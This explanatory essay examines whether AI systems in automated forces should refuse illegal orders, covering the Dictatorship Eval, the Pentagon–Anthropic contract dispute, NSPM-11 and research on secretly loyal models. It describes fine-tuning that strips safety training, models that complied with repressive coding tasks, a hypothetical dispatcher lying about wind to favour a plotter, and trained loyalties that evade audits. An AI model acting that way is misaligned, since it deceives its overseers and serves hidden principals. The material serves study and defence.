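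The law is often unclear when it matters most. A model could issue the kind of ruling that took South Korea's judges months in seconds, but nobody has agreed to treat its opinion as final. It should do better with "black-flag" orders, which are manifestly illegal, such as orders to shoot unarmed people or keep lawmakers out of their chamber. Refusing these would be worthwhile even if the model could do nothing else. However, a careful plotter would avoid such orders and isolate the ruler with patrols and roadblocks that are each legal.

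Leaders can also lie about the facts or get a lawyer to say the order is legal. A soldier at the gate can see that the crowd is unarmed, but a dispatcher may know only what the interior ministry reports. In August 2002 the US Justice Department advised the CIA that harsh interrogation methods were legal. The department withdrew its main opinion on torture in 2004, but interrogators had already relied on its advice. A model that defers to the government's lawyers would have accepted that advice, but one that doesn't is overruling the officials whose job is to interpret the law. It's hard to write a rule that handles both this case and an ordinary legal disagreement correctly.

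The military's main objection is that a model would wrongly refuse legal orders, and a rough calculation supports this. A force might receive 100,000 orders a year, ten of them illegal. A model that catches 95 per cent of illegal orders but wrongly refuses 1 per cent of legal ones would refuse nine or ten illegal orders and about 1,000 legal ones. In a war, some of those refusals would leave a hospital without air defence or a platoon without cover. Commanders would insist on an override, and coup plotters would use it. The problem is much smaller if the model judges only orders to use force at home, where a coup would happen. There might be 200 such orders a year, and if ten were illegal, the model would wrongly refuse about two legal ones.

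Finally, a ruler can order the check removed. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues got past the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, then a widely used commercial model, by training it further on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Newer models may be harder to change, but a ruler who has the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can keep trying. Refusals restrain him only if he can't install an altered model by himself, which depends on who holds the key that signs updates.

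An autocrat would more likely keep the machines' ability to refuse orders but exempt his own. His drones would then refuse a general's order to arrest the party's leaders but carry out the same order from him. This would protect him reasonably well from his subordinates but leave everyone else without protection against his orders.

### Do current models refuse?

In *The Dictatorship Eval* (2026), the political scientist Andrew Hall tested whether models follow rules like these. He wrote 138 scenarios based on what authoritarian governments have done, such as building a system to track dissidents, spreading disinformation or hiding a model's safety problems from inspectors. Some scenarios involve governments and others AI companies. The prompts came in six levels of difficulty, from a blunt request to routine work on an existing program. In March 2026 he ran them on five leading models, with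 no extra instructions from a developer. Other language models took turns scoring the answers from 1 to 5, with none scoring its own answers. A score of 4 or 5 counted as resistance.

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every blunt request, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most of them. xAI's Grok 4 complied with half, and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2 complied with nearly 80 per cent. When Hall spread a request over several messages, Claude and GPT-5.4 still resisted every time, while DeepSeek always complied. Euphemisms made all five models somewhat more compliant.

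The differences between the models almost disappeared at the hardest level. Hall asked for small, innocent-looking changes to programs whose repressive purpose was plain from the rest of the code, and all five models made nearly all of them. GPT-5.4, for example, fixed a fault in a social credit database. Claude sometimes warned that a program looked worrying and then did the work anyway, though it refused to improve one that identified dissidents.

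For automated forces, this failure matters more than the models' good scores on blunt requests. A ruler can have an arrest system built through a few hundred small repairs without ever asking for one. Human clerks and programmers have often gone along with repression in the same way, so it's unclear whether the models did worse than people would have.

Hall had not yet compared the test's scores with human judgments, and he notes that the test can't show what an official or an executive with special access could get a model to do. It contains requests for text and code, not live orders to armed machines, and he doesn't report how often models wrongly refused. Companies have since replaced the leading models he tested. He posted the scenarios and results online for others to build on, but no rerun on newer models appears to be public as of early December 2026.

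Hall isn't sure that models should refuse all these requests. A request to "optimize citizen engagement scoring" could be ordinary administration or repression, and the model often can't tell which. He also takes seriously the complaint that private companies would be dictating to an elected government. He suggests making models better at recognising what they are building and letting law and contracts determine how they respond.

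### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

That complaint about private companies reached the American courts in 2026. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, and on 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. Anthropic refused. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered Claude removed within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

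Besides the refusal, the Pentagon objected that Anthropic could change the model's guardrails and weights, and that one of its executives had questioned a contractor about Claude's part in a sensitive operation abroad, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that this raised doubts about whether the company would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding and said it had no back door or remote "kill switch". At the hearing in May, the government's lawyer argued that the main problem was trust and that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

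On 25 September the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. The majority read the law to cover any risk that someone might manipulate a product to deny its function. The company's good intentions didn't matter, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority also reasoned that the lack of a kill switch didn't rule out the risk, because Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version and the Pentagon can't keep using old versions for ever.

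Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Bot Mutiny reports that she read "manipulate" in this law as covering deceptive or subversive acts, like the sabotage it also lists, and not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms. She warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words described different threats. On the other side, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a vendor which reserves control over lawful military uses leaves commanders unsure of their tools. He was responding to a California court's decision on 27 August to set aside a separate designation under a narrower law. That court's *Order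 on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the government's record "slim".

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse expects the court to agree, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

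Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He was right that refusal rules are a form of command, because whoever decides which orders the machines refuse has a veto over the force, even if they can't send any orders themselves. In a disputed succession, a veto on one side's orders may be all the other side needs. The majority was also right that training gives a company this influence even without a kill switch. But every company that trains a model for the Pentagon has the same influence, including one that trains it to refuse nothing. Excluding Anthropic passes the veto to another supplier, or to the officials who instruct that supplier.

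### What NSPM-11 asks of vendors

The White House memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, addresses this veto by requiring agencies to ensure that no company or adversary has the "capability to prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system on which American personnel depend for their missions. Agencies must also ensure that no one can materially change such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, they must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. They can grant exceptions for up to a year at a time.

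The memorandum's text doesn't explicitly mention companies that restrict how the government uses their models, but lawyers read it as referring to them in Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), as do Nguyen and Horowitz. The exceptions may matter a good deal in practice. Breaking Defense reported in June that the National Security Agency was still using Anthropic's Claude Mythos, for which the memorandum allows a waiver.

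A remote off-switch controlled by a company clearly breaks the rule. It is less clear whether a model breaks it if the model arrives already trained to refuse illegal orders, with the government's full knowledge. The company can't intervene after delivery, but its training still prevents some uses. The memorandum also requires AI systems to operate in line with the law, so an agency that wanted a law-following model could argue that the text supports one. However, it also calls for systems to be "steerable", and it defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards a given set of objectives, which officials can use to train the model to stop refusing.

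The memorandum's rule on vendors could help prevent some coups but make others harder to stop. A company director who can disable an army's AI could decide a power struggle, so it makes sense to deny directors that ability. But the rule also takes that ability away from the supplier when it would be one of the few outsiders able to stop a president from using AI dispatchers to enforce an illegal state of emergency.

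### Secret loyalties

Published rules don't help if someone has secretly trained the model to follow different ones. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* (2026) defines a model as having a secret loyalty when someone has deliberately made it advance a particular actor's interests without telling the people who run, inspect or use it. That actor, called the principal, might be a foreign state, a company executive or, in a single-party state, the interior minister.

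Suppose that on the night of a coup, the ruler signs an order to send 40 drones to his palace. The order passes every check because his key is genuine and the order is legal and unaltered. But a minister's engineers have trained the AI dispatcher to favour the minister whenever he and the ruler are in conflict, so it sends the drones by the longest route and reports strong winds. The checks miss this because they test only the order, not the machine that carries it out.

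Some loyalties depend on a narrow trigger, such as a password, while others could have the model look for opportunities in everything it does. The model might take one fixed action or choose how best to help. A loyalty that is broad in both respects would be most useful to a plotter, but it is an open question whether anyone can build one with current methods.

Something that looks a little like a secret loyalty has already appeared by accident. In July 2025 users found that Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering some politically sensitive questions. Its maker, Musk's company xAI, acknowledged the behaviour and called it unintended.

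In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) deliberately trained three sizes of the open model Qwen-2.5 to be loyal to one politician. The models were meant to encourage users towards violence or sabotage that would help that politician, but only if the user already held extreme views of the right kind. They did so in about 70 per cent of suitable test conversations, and in at most 1 per cent when the politician was somebody else. Otherwise they behaved like normal assistants.

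The experimenters then tried to expose the loyalty through conversation alone. The most successful of their five manual techniques was asking the model directly, and even that worked only when they already knew whom to ask about.

| What the auditor knew | Direct questions that exposed the loyalty |
|---|---|
| That models can have hidden goals | 0% |
| That models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
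| What sets this loyalty off | 0% |
| Whom it favours | 10–17% |

An automated auditor did no better when it lacked the politician's name. When it knew both the name and the trigger, the behaviour appeared in 40 to 50 per cent of audits. But the smallest model gave similar-looking answers in 70 per cent of audits before any loyalty training, so a suspicious answer, on its own, is weak evidence that a model has been trained to be loyal.

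Lamerton and Roger consider it too expensive to test every possible principal with every possible trigger. A ruler has an easier task because he can list the people who might replace him. Testing 12 names with 50 triggers, at 20 conversations per pair, would take 12,000 conversations. Any government could afford that, but the tests would still miss a trigger that wasn't on his list.

Checking the training data worked better. A second model read 100 random training conversations and rated how worrying each one was. When one in eight conversations was planted, five of the seven with the worst rating were planted. When one in 32 was planted, one of the three with the worst rating was. These samples are tiny, but a single planted conversation is enough to start an investigation. The method is likely to fail against a cleverer attacker, since other experiments have passed traits to a model through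 data that looks harmless.

### Looking inside the model

Inspectors with access to a model's internals have done considerably better than those who can only talk to it. In 2025 Anthropic gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with the weights and some of the training data succeeded, and the team that could only talk to the model failed, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*.

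Two newer methods examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. The first, in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), trains a reference model on ordinary text to reproduce the activations of the model being inspected. The reference model learns the normal behaviour but not the hidden one, so the two models' activations differ sharply when a prompt triggers the hidden behaviour. The inspector doesn't need to know the trigger, but at least one test prompt has to contain it. The method would probably work less well on a loyalty that is always active, because the reference model would learn that too.

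The other method uses probes, small programs trained to recognise lies from a model's activations. An earlier team found probes ineffective on models that lie about a hidden goal. *Telling FIBS* (October 2026) reports that probes trained on a much wider range of falsehoods were highly effective in the same test. This is real progress, but an AI dispatcher may be able to quietly pick a slow route without stating anything false.

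The inspectors' tools can be compromised too. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* cites an experiment in which 32 poisoned training examples planted a hidden weakness in a program that screens a model's inputs and outputs. The paper recommends that governments get their testing tools from somebody other than the model's supplier, and that AI companies restrict access to training even for their own executives. Insiders are a danger partly because they have direct access to the training systems and data, according to *AI Integrity* (2026). In an autocracy, those insiders are the engineers the ruler already has trouble supervising. He could at least have several rival teams examine copies of the weights, which they could do without being able to change the original.

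If a ruler's drones refuse his order during a coup and cite the constitution, he will struggle to tell whether they are following the law or taking orders from a minister involved in the coup. Drones that follow the law would also refuse the minister's illegal orders, but the ruler may be arrested before he can see how they respond to them.
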